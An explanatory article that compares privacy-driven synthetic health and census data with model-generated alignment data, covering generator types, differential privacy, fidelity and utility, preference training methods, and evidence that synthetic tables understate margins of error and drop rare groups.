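# What the failures of privacy-driven synthetic data predict about alignment training on model-generated data

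## What are privacy-driven synthetic data and model-generated alignment data?

Synthetic data are records that a model generates for use in place of real ones. Hospitals and statistical agencies release them to protect privacy. For example, a hospital can give a researcher a table of invented patients whose ages, diagnoses and test results follow much the same patterns as those of the real patients, without releasing the real records. Developers of artificial intelligence use synthetic data for alignment, the work of getting a language model to behave as they intend. Alignment takes a very large number of examples of better and worse behaviour, which other language models can write and grade for a fraction of what people cost.

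In both practices, someone fits a model to limited real data, uses the model to generate new data, and relies on the new data as though it had come from the original source. Health researchers and official statisticians have about two decades of experience with the problems this can cause. Their experience is a natural source of predictions about alignment training, where the practice is only a few years old.

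### Why hospitals and agencies release invented records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union limit what hospitals may do with patients' records. According to Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, researchers usually make complex legal arrangements and then work on the hospital's own computers, with restricted access to outside data, code and models. Several hospitals can also train a shared model without pooling their records (federated learning), but this is technically demanding. Marino, Cassidy and colleagues (2025), in *Medical data sharing and synthetic clinical data generation*, present synthetic records as a way around these layers of institutional and legal permission.

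The statistician Donald Rubin proposed privacy-driven synthetic data for government surveys in 1993, as Reiter recounts in *Synthetic Data*. Until then, agencies had protected people by slightly altering real records, for instance by swapping values between respondents. As more personal information became available elsewhere, attackers had a better chance of linking an altered record to a name. Rubin's method instead releases no real records. The agency draws a new random sample of people from the list used for the original survey. It has no answers from most of them, so it fills in their answers with a model fitted to the original survey. It repeats this procedure and publishes several versions. An analyst runs the same calculation on every version, averages the results, and uses the differences between them to estimate the margin of error. Statisticians already used this technique, called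 multiple imputation, for survey questions that respondents had skipped.

Reiter calls such data fully synthetic. In the same journal issue, Roderick Little proposed partially synthetic data, which keeps the original respondents and replaces only some of their values. The US Federal Reserve Board uses this method in its Survey of Consumer Finances, replacing the monetary figures most likely to identify a respondent.

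The US Longitudinal Business Database shows why an agency might go further. It holds the payroll and number of employees of every establishment with paid staff since 1975. The figures come from tax files, so the law protects all of them, and even the fact that a business filed taxes. Swapping enough values to protect the data would have made the relationships between the swapped variables useless, and disguising a few very large firms would have taken enormous amounts of noise. The Census Bureau and the tax authority agreed to a public version only if it was synthetic. Synthetic health data have followed. *Statistical properties and privacy guarantees of an original distance-based fully synthetic data* (2023) lists synthetic versions of the French national health data system, a large US collection of COVID-19 records, and cancer data from the National Disease Registration Service.

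### How a generator works

A generator is the model that produces the synthetic data. Ideally, it would learn how often every combination of values occurs in the real table and draw new rows with those frequencies. No hospital has enough patients for that, because forty yes-or-no columns allow about a trillion combinations. Every generator therefore relies on some simplification, and the main families of generators use different ones.

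Sequential regression builds a row one column at a time. It draws an age, then a sex given that age, then a diagnosis given both, and so on. The Census Bureau built its synthetic business database this way, with logistic regressions for yes-or-no columns and linear regressions for quantities. Other agencies use decision trees for each step. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) mentions the software package synthpop, which also draws from conditional distributions fitted to the confidential data.

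Bayesian networks model only some of the relationships between columns. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with PrivBayes, a widely used example. The program finds the columns that carry the most information about one another, links them in a graph, and stores frequency tables only for the linked groups. It then generates rows from those tables, ignoring any direct relationship that the graph leaves out.

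The remaining families use neural networks. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to turn random numbers into rows and another to tell those rows from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. CTGAN adapts this design to tables that mix numbers and categories, and during training it picks uncommon categories more often than they occur in the data. A variational autoencoder learns to compress a row into a short list of numbers and rebuild the row from that list, so it can generate new rows from random lists. TVAE is the tabular version. Diffusion models such as TabDDPM add noise to real rows in small steps and learn to reverse each step, then generate new rows by starting from pure noise and applying the reversed steps. GReaT writes each row as text, trains an existing language model further on that text, and uses the model to generate more rows.

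### Privacy, fidelity and utility

A synthetic record can still reveal information about a real person. Reiter gives an example with four yes-or-no questions, which have sixteen possible combinations of answers. Suppose one person in the confidential data answered no to all four, and the agency draws synthetic rows using exactly the observed frequencies as probabilities. If a synthetic row has four noes, an attacker knows that somebody in the real data gave those answers. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* adds that no objective test can certify a synthetic dataset as anonymous, which leaves its status under HIPAA and GDPR unclear.

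Differential privacy replaces such case-by-case checks with a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what an agency releases. Let M be the procedure that produces the release, with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible releases,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

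The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. Adding or removing a person can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and 7.4 times at ε = 2. A smaller epsilon means more privacy but usually requires more noise, which in health data can hide a rare disease as well as an individual patient. PrivBayes adds the noise to its frequency tables. Neural generators commonly limit how far a single record can move the network in one training step, and add noise to that step. Many of them satisfy a slightly weaker definition, which allows a small probability δ of exceeding the limit. Nanevski and colleagues aimed for an ε between 0.5 and 2, with δ at one in 100,000, when they trained a private GAN on health data.

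Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match the statistical properties of the real data. One can compare single columns (is the average age the same?), pairs of columns (does blood pressure rise with age as it does in the real data?), or whole tables, for instance by training a classifier to tell real rows from synthetic ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, fidelity is high by that measure. An artifact is a pattern that comes from the generator and has no counterpart in the world. The tail of a distribution is its rare cases, such as people with uncommon diseases or from small ethnic groups.

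Utility is a separate property, defined as how well an analysis or model built on synthetic data performs on real data. The standard test is called "train on synthetic, test on real", and *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (2017) sets out the procedure. The researcher splits the real data in two, fits the generator to one part, trains a predictive model on the generator's output, and measures the model's accuracy on the other part. Nanevski and colleagues also train a second model on real records and test it on the same held-back cases. Close scores suggest that the synthetic data can replace the real data for that prediction task. The reverse test, training on real data and testing on synthetic data, is less informative because a generator that produces only a few typical kinds of patient can still pass it.

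Fidelity and utility can both start high and then decline. Distribution drift is a growing gap between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. In model collapse, which can occur when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear first and quality declines later.

### One prompt through alignment training

After its initial training, a language model continues the text it is given. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that such a model may answer a question with more questions, and may produce offensive or dangerous material. Alignment data are the examples developers use to change this behaviour. The most common form is preference data, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. People supplied the labels in the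 original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the labels come from a language model, called an AI judge.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline in which models do all of this work. The pipeline draws a short description of a fictional person at random from a public collection, which keeps the conversations varied. A language model then writes a message that this person might send. For example, a retired teacher might ask how to dispute a phone bill. The same model answers the message twice, with different random seeds. A second, larger model votes on the two answers 32 times, with their order shuffled because judges can favour an answer for its position. The majority decides which answer is labelled chosen and which rejected. A pair of everyday conversations made this way costs about one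 cent, against an estimated $1.30 for a pair with a human label.

The judge's instructions can be brief. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) tells the judge to choose the response, A or B, that better satisfies the user's intent, using helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where it applies, creativity as criteria.

The labels are then used to train the model, which researchers call the policy. The policy usually learns first to imitate good responses, which in the pipeline of Banerjee and colleagues are the chosen ones. A fixed copy of the resulting model serves as the reference, and later training should keep the policy close to it. Training can then follow one of two routes, both of which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) derive from the same formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

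On the longer route, developers fit a reward model, which gives a response a score r. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting consists of finding the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Only differences count: adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change nothing. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score while charging a penalty for distance from the reference. A number β sets the size of the penalty. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy that strikes the best balance is

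policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference writes two responses equally often and one of them scores a point higher. At β = 1 the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other; at β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as often. A low β turns a small difference in score into near-certainty, whether or not the score is right. And because the formula multiplies, a response to which the reference gives no probability at all stays at zero, however high its reward.

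Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the shorter route, skips the reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(policy(y | x)/reference(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The term with Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a quantity that training can minimise directly over the labelled pairs, with a the chosen response and b the rejected one:

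loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(policy(a | x)/reference(a | x)) − log(policy(b | x)/reference(b | x))]).

In effect DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against where the reference stood.

### Critiques and red-teaming prompts

Critique data are written assessments of what is wrong with a response. They give reasons, whereas a preference label records only a choice and so carries very little information. The best-known early use of critique data is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. In Liu and colleagues' summary, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a list of written principles (the constitution), and revises it. The revisions become examples to imitate. In a further stage, the model writes two answers, an AI judge picks one, and training continues on these preferences as described above. Critiques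 can also train the judge. *RightDiff* (2026) had a large language model write comparisons and used 50,000 of them to train smaller models as judges.

Red-teaming data are prompts written to provoke unsafe behaviour. Patel describes the simplest way to train on them, which is to pair a harmful request with a refusal and have the model imitate the refusal. Developers can also use the prompts in the preference stage, where the judge chooses between a response that complies and one that declines. They also hold some back to test the finished model.

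### How far developers now rely on model-written data

When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including conversations, responses in line with the constitution's values, and rankings of possible responses. This data can be used to train later versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text, and prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning, as parts of a corpus of more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the preference data came from models. An external assessment, AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, found that Anthropic's summaries describe training data mostly at a high level.

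*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for alignment training, takes 75,815 prompts from a well-known human preference dataset for its final stage. It does not train on the dataset's human labels, and instead uses an openly available reward model to score every response. Liu and colleagues note, however, that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

### Copying a population and changing a model

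A synthetic health table is meant to copy a real population, so anyone with access to the real records can check it against them. Alignment data are meant to change how a model behaves, and there is no population of ideal conversations to compare them with. A training set may deliberately include rejected responses that the model should not imitate, or a far higher share of dangerous requests than users send, though a similar imbalance would be an error in a hospital table.

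Privacy-driven synthetic data and model-generated alignment data are closest in purpose when a model supplies preference labels. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a person would prefer one response with the probability that a model would. Here the model's output stands in for people's judgments, so one can ask how faithfully the AI judge reproduces those judgments, just as one can ask how faithfully a generator of patient records reproduces real patients' data.

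## Can results obtained from synthetic health data be trusted?

Averages, percentages and other simple estimates from synthetic health data are often close to those from the real records, at least when the generator is good and the table has few columns. The margins of error are much less reliable. An analyst who treats synthetic rows as real patients will be overconfident in the results, sometimes extremely so, and the usual quality checks do not detect this.

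### Diagnostic and predictive models

The broadest recent evidence comes from medical images. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies that generated images such as X-rays and MRI scans and trained diagnostic models on them. In segmentation, a model outlines a tumour or an organ, and the Dice coefficient measures how well its outline overlaps with a reference outline, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Compared with training on real images, training on synthetic images alone lowered the Dice coefficient by a median of 10.2% in relative terms, so a score of 0.80 would fall to about 0.72.

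Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped a little. The median gain was 4.3% in accuracy, 5.3% in recall (the share of true cases the model finds) and 1.2% in the Dice coefficient. But a hospital that can't release its scans is asking others to train on synthetic ones alone, so for privacy purposes the relevant figure is the 10% loss from replacing real images.

None of these medians is precise. More than 80% of the studies left out the sample size or any measure of variation, so the reviewers could not do a proper meta-analysis. They judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias. Three quarters of the studies used GANs and 28 used newer diffusion models, so the figures may understate what current generators can do.

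Nanevski and colleagues compared 11 generators of tabular patient records on nine datasets, using 33 measures of fidelity, utility and privacy. No generator ranked best on all three. Adversarial random forests, which use decision trees, and a diffusion model called TabDiff ranked well on fidelity and utility. The three generators with differential privacy generally ranked best on privacy but worst on fidelity and utility.

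The team also tried to predict the best generator for a dataset from simple properties such as its size and share of yes-or-no columns. This didn't work, but nine datasets are too few to rule it out. They trained most generators only once per dataset, with the recommended settings. They dropped a twelfth generator from the analysis because it mostly produced copies of two rows.

Settings can matter more than the choice of generator. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (Escudié, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) compared seven generators on four tables. Only one table holds health data, covering a million cases from the German cancer registries. The others contain shellfish measurements and two sets of US census records. The team tried 150 to 350 settings for each generator on each table, except for the language-model generator GReaT, which took too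 much computation to tune.

Tuning the diffusion model TabDDPM on the cancer data cut its average error in how often pairs of values occur together from 0.0475 to 0.0006. That moved it from second-worst of the seven to second-best. A benchmark that mostly keeps the default settings, like the one by Nanevski and colleagues, therefore partly measures how well those defaults suit the data.

PrivSyn, a statistical method, ranked first on the main measure for pairs of columns wherever Escudié and colleagues applied it. PrivSyn can provide differential privacy, but to compare it fairly with generators that can't, they set ε to 100 million, which amounts to no privacy. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence of the quality a hospital would get at ε = 1.

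The same benchmark shows how misleading a fidelity score can be. A generator called PGM matched the frequencies in each column of the cancer data almost exactly. One column in that data holds a full diagnosis code and another holds the code's first three characters, but in 93% of PGM's synthetic records the two were inconsistent.

Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, looked for less obvious errors of this kind. They used a simulated population of 50,000 adults, so they knew which variables influenced which. All four of their generators reproduced the individual columns. The researchers then trained a model of five-year cardiovascular risk on each synthetic dataset and checked its predictions against the original population. They plotted observed risk against predicted risk, where a slope of 1 means the predictions are right on average at every level of risk.

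For the best generator, a GAN, the slope differed from 1 by only 0.048, slightly less than the 0.065 for a model trained on the original data. But when the population was divided into fifths by social disadvantage, the slope was off by between 0.15 and 0.35 in every fifth, compared with at most 0.08 for the model trained on the original data. Presumably the GAN's errors in different groups cancelled out across the whole population. The diffusion model in the same study also exaggerated the effects of several risk factors.

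Kuo and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 80% of evaluations relied mainly on statistical similarity and predictive performance. Medical researchers usually want to estimate something else, such as the size of a treatment's effect or the difference between two groups.

### Repeating published studies

A more direct test is to repeat a published study's analysis on a synthetic version of its data and see whether the findings hold. Kapar, Günther and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Reproduce Real-World Findings in Epidemiology?*, did this for six publications, five of which used the German National Cohort, a long-term study of more than 200,000 people.

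They generated the data with an adversarial random forest, which first shuffles each column of the real table separately to break the relationships between columns. It then trains many decision trees to distinguish real rows from shuffled ones by splitting the rows into smaller and smaller groups. It generates new rows and trains again until the trees can no longer distinguish real rows from artificial ones. Within each final group the columns are roughly independent, so the method can draw each value separately and still keep most of the relationships in the full table.

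Most findings held up in the synthetic data. The table below gives the average overlap between the 95% intervals from the original and synthetic data for one main analysis in each of five studies. An overlap of 1 means the intervals coincide. The last column shows the overlap when the researchers first cut the dataset down to the variables the analysis needed.

| Topic | Participants | Variables | Overlap, full table | Overlap, reduced table |
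|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 98,332 | 7 | 0.82 | – |
| Early heart attack | 1,713 | 12 | 0.82 | – |
| Children's physical activity | 262 | 28 | 0.79 | – |
| Type 1 diabetes | 101,570 | 19 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Loneliness in the pandemic | 113,527 | 47 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

The sixth study, on body measurements, also replicated closely, even though a third of its values were missing.

The loneliness study had the most participants and the worst match. Of its 47 variables, 44 were categorical, with 230 categories in total, and the synthetic data especially distorted the estimated effects of sex and of having a partner. The match improved when the researchers summed the questionnaire answers into total scores and synthesised only the nine variables in the final regression. But this requires the data holder to know what the analyst will do with the data, and a hospital that publishes a table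 for general use usually doesn't know this.

Very small groups were also a problem. The comparison group in the heart attack study contained six people with high blood pressure, and the typical synthetic version contained thirteen.

These favorable results have two further limitations. Adversarial random forests do not provide differential privacy, so the people in the data had no formal privacy guarantee. Also, for each study, Kapar and colleagues trained 100 generators, drew 20 datasets from each, and reported the median result across all 2,000. A researcher who downloads synthetic data normally gets only one dataset, and its result may differ from that median.

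Two members of the team helped develop the method. But it also ranks highly in the separate benchmark by Nanevski and colleagues, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its performance.

### When one synthetic dataset reverses a decision

A single synthetic dataset can differ enough from a typical one to change whether patients get a treatment. In *Who Needs Real Data Anyway?*, van der Linden, Pouwels and colleagues (2025) simulated a 1,000-patient trial of "shamectomy", an imaginary operation to prevent an imaginary disease called shame. Health economists judge such an operation by its cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is equivalent to a year in full health. In the original data, shamectomy cost €25,848 per QALY. This was above the researchers' limit of €20,000, so the advice would be not to reimburse it.

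They then made 500 synthetic versions of the trial with the Synthpop package's default settings. Taken together, the 500 versions gave a cost of €25,857 per QALY, almost exactly the original figure. But in 75 of them, or 15%, the cost fell below €20,000 and the advice changed to yes. Synthpop has an option called proper synthesis, which also draws the parameters of its fitted model at random to reflect uncertainty about them. With this option, the advice changed in 24% of the datasets.

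Synthetic data reversed the decision more often when the original trial was smaller. With 10,000 patients, none of the synthetic datasets reversed it. With 500, 18% did. With 50, 17% of the datasets contained too few events to analyse, and 61% of the rest reversed the decision. The original cost per QALY also differed between these simulated trials, so sample size doesn't explain the whole pattern. Still, van der Linden and colleagues note that only 6% of clinical trials have more than 1,000 participants.

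When the researchers generated 10,000 synthetic patients from the original 1,000, none of the 500 datasets reversed the decision. A larger synthetic dataset follows the original result more closely because less depends on which rows the generator happens to draw. But the original result still comes from 1,000 patients and could itself be wrong by chance. An analyst who treats the 10,000 rows as 10,000 real patients will calculate a margin of error that is much too small. Van der Linden and colleagues warn data owners against inflating their datasets for this reason.

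### Why the margins of error come out too small

The error is easy to calculate for an average. Suppose a hospital has n real patients and wants to estimate the mean age of the population they came from. If ages have standard deviation σ, the sample mean typically differs from the population mean by about σ/√n, its standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the sample mean.

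Now the hospital fits a generator and releases m synthetic patients. Their mean age differs from the population mean for two reasons. The real patients were a chance sample, which contributes a variance of σ²/n. The synthetic patients are a further chance sample from the fitted model, which contributes σ²/m. Variances from independent sources add up:

σ²/n + σ²/m = (σ²/m) × (1 + m/n).

An analyst who takes the synthetic rows for real ones calculates only σ/√m, the naive standard error. Taking the square root of the whole expression gives the correction:

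corrected standard error = naive standard error × √(1 + m/n).

Raab and colleagues proposed this formula in 2016 for releases of a single synthetic dataset. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (2023), Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues derived it for a wide class of estimates, including regression coefficients, and stated its assumptions. Releasing multiple synthetic versions, as Rubin proposed, avoids the problem, but each extra version raises the risk of revealing something about a real person.

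When the synthetic dataset is the same size as the real one, the naive standard error must be multiplied by √2, or about 1.41, because it is 29% too small. Without this correction, a 95% confidence interval contains the true value only 83% of the time, and a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 17%.

Generating more rows makes the naive analysis worse. Suppose a hospital turns 1,000 real records into 100,000 synthetic ones, and a measurement has a standard deviation of 10. The naive standard error is 10/√100,000 = 0.032. The correction factor is √(1 + 100) = 10.05, so the corrected standard error is 0.318, and the naive interval is one tenth as wide as it should be. The 1,000 real records alone would give 10/√1,000 = 0.316, and no number of synthetic rows can bring the standard error below that. Generating 100,000 rows instead of 1,000 removes most of the noise from drawing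 synthetic rows, which lowers the corrected standard error from 0.447 to 0.318, but the extra rows add no information about the population.

### Testing the correction

Decruyenaere and colleagues checked the formula against simulated patients with five variables: age, disease stage, a biomarker, whether they received a therapy, and whether they died. They drew 200 samples at each of five sizes: 50, 160, 500, 1,600 and 5,000 patients. They trained each generator on every sample and produced a synthetic dataset of the same size. Because they knew the true values, they could compare the standard error an analyst would calculate with how much the estimates varied over the 200 runs.

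Synthpop behaved roughly as the formula predicts. With 5,000 patients, its naive standard error for mean age was 27% too small, and those for the effects of age and therapy on death were 30% too small. CTGAN's overconfidence grew with more real data. Its naive standard error for mean age was 46% too small with 50 patients and 79% too small with 5,000, so with 5,000 the estimates varied almost five times as much as an analyst would think.

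The team then repeated the exercise with real data, treating the 45,222 complete records in Adult, a standard US census dataset, as the whole population. They drew 200 samples of 5,000 records and made a synthetic dataset of the same size from each. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

| Data | Mean age, naive | Mean age, corrected | Effect of age on income, naive | Effect of age on income, corrected |
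|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sample | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN, default settings | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

For mean age with Synthpop, the experimental results almost exactly match the formula's predictions of 83% before correction and 95% after it. The correction falls short for the effect of age on income. The simple derivation applies to generators with a fixed statistical form that suits the data, but here Synthpop used flexible decision trees for some columns. It also generated income from columns that were already synthetic. Decruyenaere and colleagues therefore call the correction a minimum.

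With CTGAN the correction hardly helps. It widens the interval by a factor of only 1.41, but CTGAN's estimates of mean age varied about 16 times as much from one dataset to the next as the naive standard error implies. On average the estimates were only 1.6% too low, which most users would consider good.

### Why the correction fails for deep generators

The formula accounts for the random sampling of both real and synthetic patients. It assumes that the generator adds no other error and that the estimates improve in proportion to the square root of the real sample size, but neural generators meet neither condition.

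A neural network flexible enough to reproduce a complicated table can also memorise the individual patients in it. Developers prevent this with regularisation, which constrains the network during training but also makes the synthetic data differ from the real sample. They choose the strength of regularisation to do well on some overall criterion, and that strength may be a poor choice for estimating mean age or the effect of a drug. This adds bias and extra variation to the estimates, and the formula has no term for either.

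These errors also shrink slowly. Going from 50 real patients to 5,000 should make a standard error ten times smaller. From the rates that Decruyenaere and colleagues estimated, CTGAN's error became only about six times smaller for mean age and 2.4 times smaller for the share of patients on therapy. The naive standard error still falls at the normal rate because it is calculated from the number of rows, so it understates the real error by a larger factor as the dataset grows. Generating more synthetic rows from the same network wouldn't fix this, since they would all carry the same error from training.

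The comparison was somewhat unfair to CTGAN. The researchers told Synthpop which of the five variables depended on which, while CTGAN had to learn this from the data. Neural networks are also built for larger tables than this one. The study didn't include diffusion models or language models, although the team expects the same problem in any generator that balances its errors against a single overall criterion. Three generators with differential privacy showed the same overconfidence as the rest.

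*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a wider review of the statistics. It states that Rubin's approach supports valid conclusions when the models used to generate and analyse the data both meet their assumptions, whereas a deep generator needs a separate check or correction.

### How tuning for fidelity erased a treatment effect

Wider intervals could in principle fix overconfidence, but CTGAN also got one of the main medical findings wrong in the simulation with five variables. The therapy affected patients' risk of death, but this effect disappeared in CTGAN's synthetic data. With 5,000 patients, the average estimate was off by 101% of the true effect, which puts it at almost exactly zero. The estimated effect of age on death was off by 98%.

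The researchers had tuned this version of CTGAN, and it scored better on fidelity than the version with default settings, so poor settings can't explain the result. The problem was the fidelity score, which compared the real and synthetic distributions of each column separately and averaged the results, so it didn't measure relationships between columns.

A score that compares columns one at a time can miss whether a drug works. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients receive a drug and that 150 of the 1,000 die. If 50 of the deaths are among treated patients and 100 among untreated ones, the drug halves the risk of death. If there are 75 deaths in each group, it has no effect. In both cases the table has 500 treated patients and 150 deaths, so the score is the same. Tuning a generator on that score therefore does not favor the table in which the drug works.

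Larger samples didn't recover the effect. The average error was 105% with 50 patients and 101% with 5,000. The correction to the standard error wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the naive standard error was only 14% too small in this case. An analyst would have found a narrow interval around zero and concluded that the therapy made no difference.

Generators other than neural networks can also have this weakness. One of the Bayesian networks in the study was given the correct map of which variables influence which, and it still lost about 55% of the therapy's effect. It had to sort patients' ages into bands before modelling deaths, which left it with too many combinations to estimate well. Decruyenaere and colleagues suggest designing generators around the quantity an analyst wants to estimate, which again requires the data owner to know the analysis in advance.

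## What do tabular generators leave out, and what do they invent?

Generators of tabular data tend to leave out rare categories and small groups, and they produce combinations of values that no real person has. The omissions have three causes: the real sample may contain too few cases, training rewards a good fit to common cases, and privacy noise hides small counts. Nearly every record in a wide synthetic table can be an invented combination without making a predictive model worse. Invented records do harm when they change the relationship that an analyst wants to estimate.

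### Rare cases missing from the sample

Suppose one patient in 5,000 has a certain diagnosis, and a hospital trains a generator on 5,000 records. Each record lacks the diagnosis with probability 1 − 1/5,000, so the chance that all of them lack it is

(1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.37.

If the sample misses the diagnosis, the generator cannot learn that it exists. Even a generator that reproduces the sample's frequencies perfectly can lose the diagnosis, because it draws rows at random. If the sample contains one such patient, there is a 37% chance that 5,000 synthetic rows will contain none. Across both draws, the diagnosis is missing from the synthetic table 53% of the time. The hospital would need about 15,000 real records to reduce the risk of missing it in the sample to 5%.

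Combinations this rare often appear when an analyst looks at two columns together. If one person in 50 belongs to an ethnic group and one in 100 has a disease, and the two are unrelated, then one person in 5,000 belongs to the group and has the disease.

A group that does appear in the sample may still be too small to describe accurately. If ten patients each have a 20% risk of dying from a disease, there is an 11% chance that none of them dies. If none does, a generator trained on those ten could learn that the disease is never fatal in their group.

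### What training rewards

Rare groups can also drop out during training. Most generators learn by reducing an error averaged over all records, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the table, and an adjustment to the generator raises that group's error from 0.20 to 0.30 while lowering everyone else's from 0.200 to 0.198. The first change adds 0.001 to the average and the second subtracts about 0.002, so the average falls and training tends toward the adjustment. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* similarly argues that optimising a predictive model's average error can hide errors for a small subgroup.

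GANs can also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of record in the real data. If the generator drops a group that makes up 1% of the real table, all other rows appear only 1.01 times as often as they should. The discriminator is the network that tries to tell real rows from synthetic ones. Given one of those other rows, even the best possible discriminator would put the chance that it is real at 49.75% instead of 50%, a difference that a discriminator trained on limited data can easily miss.

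Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, found an extreme case with PATE-GAN, a generator that can provide differential privacy. It divides the real data among several "teacher" discriminators, whose votes train a "student" discriminator, and the generator learns from the student. They trained it on images of handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights to a tenth of the largest class. PATE-GAN produced no eights at all, even with the privacy noise switched off. Several hundred eights remained, so neither noise nor a lack of examples explains the loss. They suspect that the teachers failed to pass the eights on to the student as real.

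### How privacy noise hides small counts

A standard way to publish a count with differential privacy is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. One person can change a count by at most one, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the noise exceeds a positive number t with probability ½ × e^(−t/2).

This noise would give about half of all empty categories a positive count. To publish fewer of these, a data owner can release only categories whose noisy count reaches a threshold, such as 5. A category with three real patients then passes only if the noise is at least 2, which has a probability of ½ × e^(−1), or 18%, so it is left out 82% of the time.

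| True count | Chance of suppression | Typical noise relative to the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | – |
| 3 | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% |
| 10 | 4% | 28% |
| 300 | practically 0% | 0.9% |

The last column is the standard deviation of the noise, 2.8, divided by the true count. The noise has the same size for every category, so it can overwhelm a count of three but hardly affects a count of 300. The first row shows that with the threshold at 5, about 4% of empty categories still pass, so a table with 10,000 empty combinations would gain about 400 invented ones. Lowering the threshold would keep more of the rare categories but add more invented ones.

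PrivBayes uses no such threshold. It sets negative noisy counts to zero and then rescales the counts into probabilities. In the example above, the noise for an empty category is positive half the time and averages 2 when it is positive, so the category gains one imaginary person on average. A category of 300 gains nothing on average, because its noisy count is almost never negative. Together, the two steps therefore shift probability from large categories to small ones.

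### Why extra rows did not help small groups

Ganev and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They compared PrivBayes with PATE-GAN and DP-WGAN, a GAN that adds noise during training. Besides the digits, they used US census records, Texas hospital discharges and customers' shopping records. For most settings they trained ten generators and drew ten synthetic datasets from each. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic data and tested them on real records. One task was to predict whether a hospital stay would last a week or more.

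As ε fell, PrivBayes made small groups larger and large ones smaller. The researchers call this a "Robin Hood effect" and attribute it to clipping negative counts. PATE-GAN usually did the reverse, a "Matthew effect". When the researchers reduced one sex to less than a quarter of the patients in the Texas data, PATE-GAN generated very few patients of that sex at nearly every level of privacy. DP-WGAN had mixed effects.

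Yet classifiers lost more accuracy on small groups, or lost it more erratically, whether the generator had enlarged those groups or shrunk them. Enlarging them probably didn't help because PrivBayes's extra rows come from noise and add no information about the people in the group. Large groups lost accuracy too, but less. Accuracy also fell on larger classes that somewhat resembled the rare one. When eights were cut to a quarter, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's images did notably worse on twos, fives and nines.

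The classifiers were all logistic regressions, and better private generators have since appeared. But a recent comparison on health data also suggests that more rows for a minority do not guarantee fairer predictions. *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (Alattal, Draghi and colleagues, 2026) tested five generators on 10,000 heart attack records and 1,879 diabetes records, making 150 synthetic versions of each dataset with every generator. CTGAN and CopulaGAN, a related method, kept every category. A variational autoencoder and DECAF, a GAN built around a map of causes and effects, left out some ethnic groups entirely.

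The fifth generator, BayesBoost, is a Bayesian network that deliberately produces more records of underrepresented patients. It nearly doubled the share of some minorities, and its data gave the most accurate predictions overall. The researchers also measured equalised odds, which requires a model to have the same rates of correct and false alarms in every group. They divided each group's results by those for Asian patients, so a ratio of 1 means equality. With the original heart data, the clearest deviation from equality was a ratio of about 1.2. With BayesBoost's data, the ratio rose to between 1.5 and 1.7 for one ethnic group and fell to about half for another.

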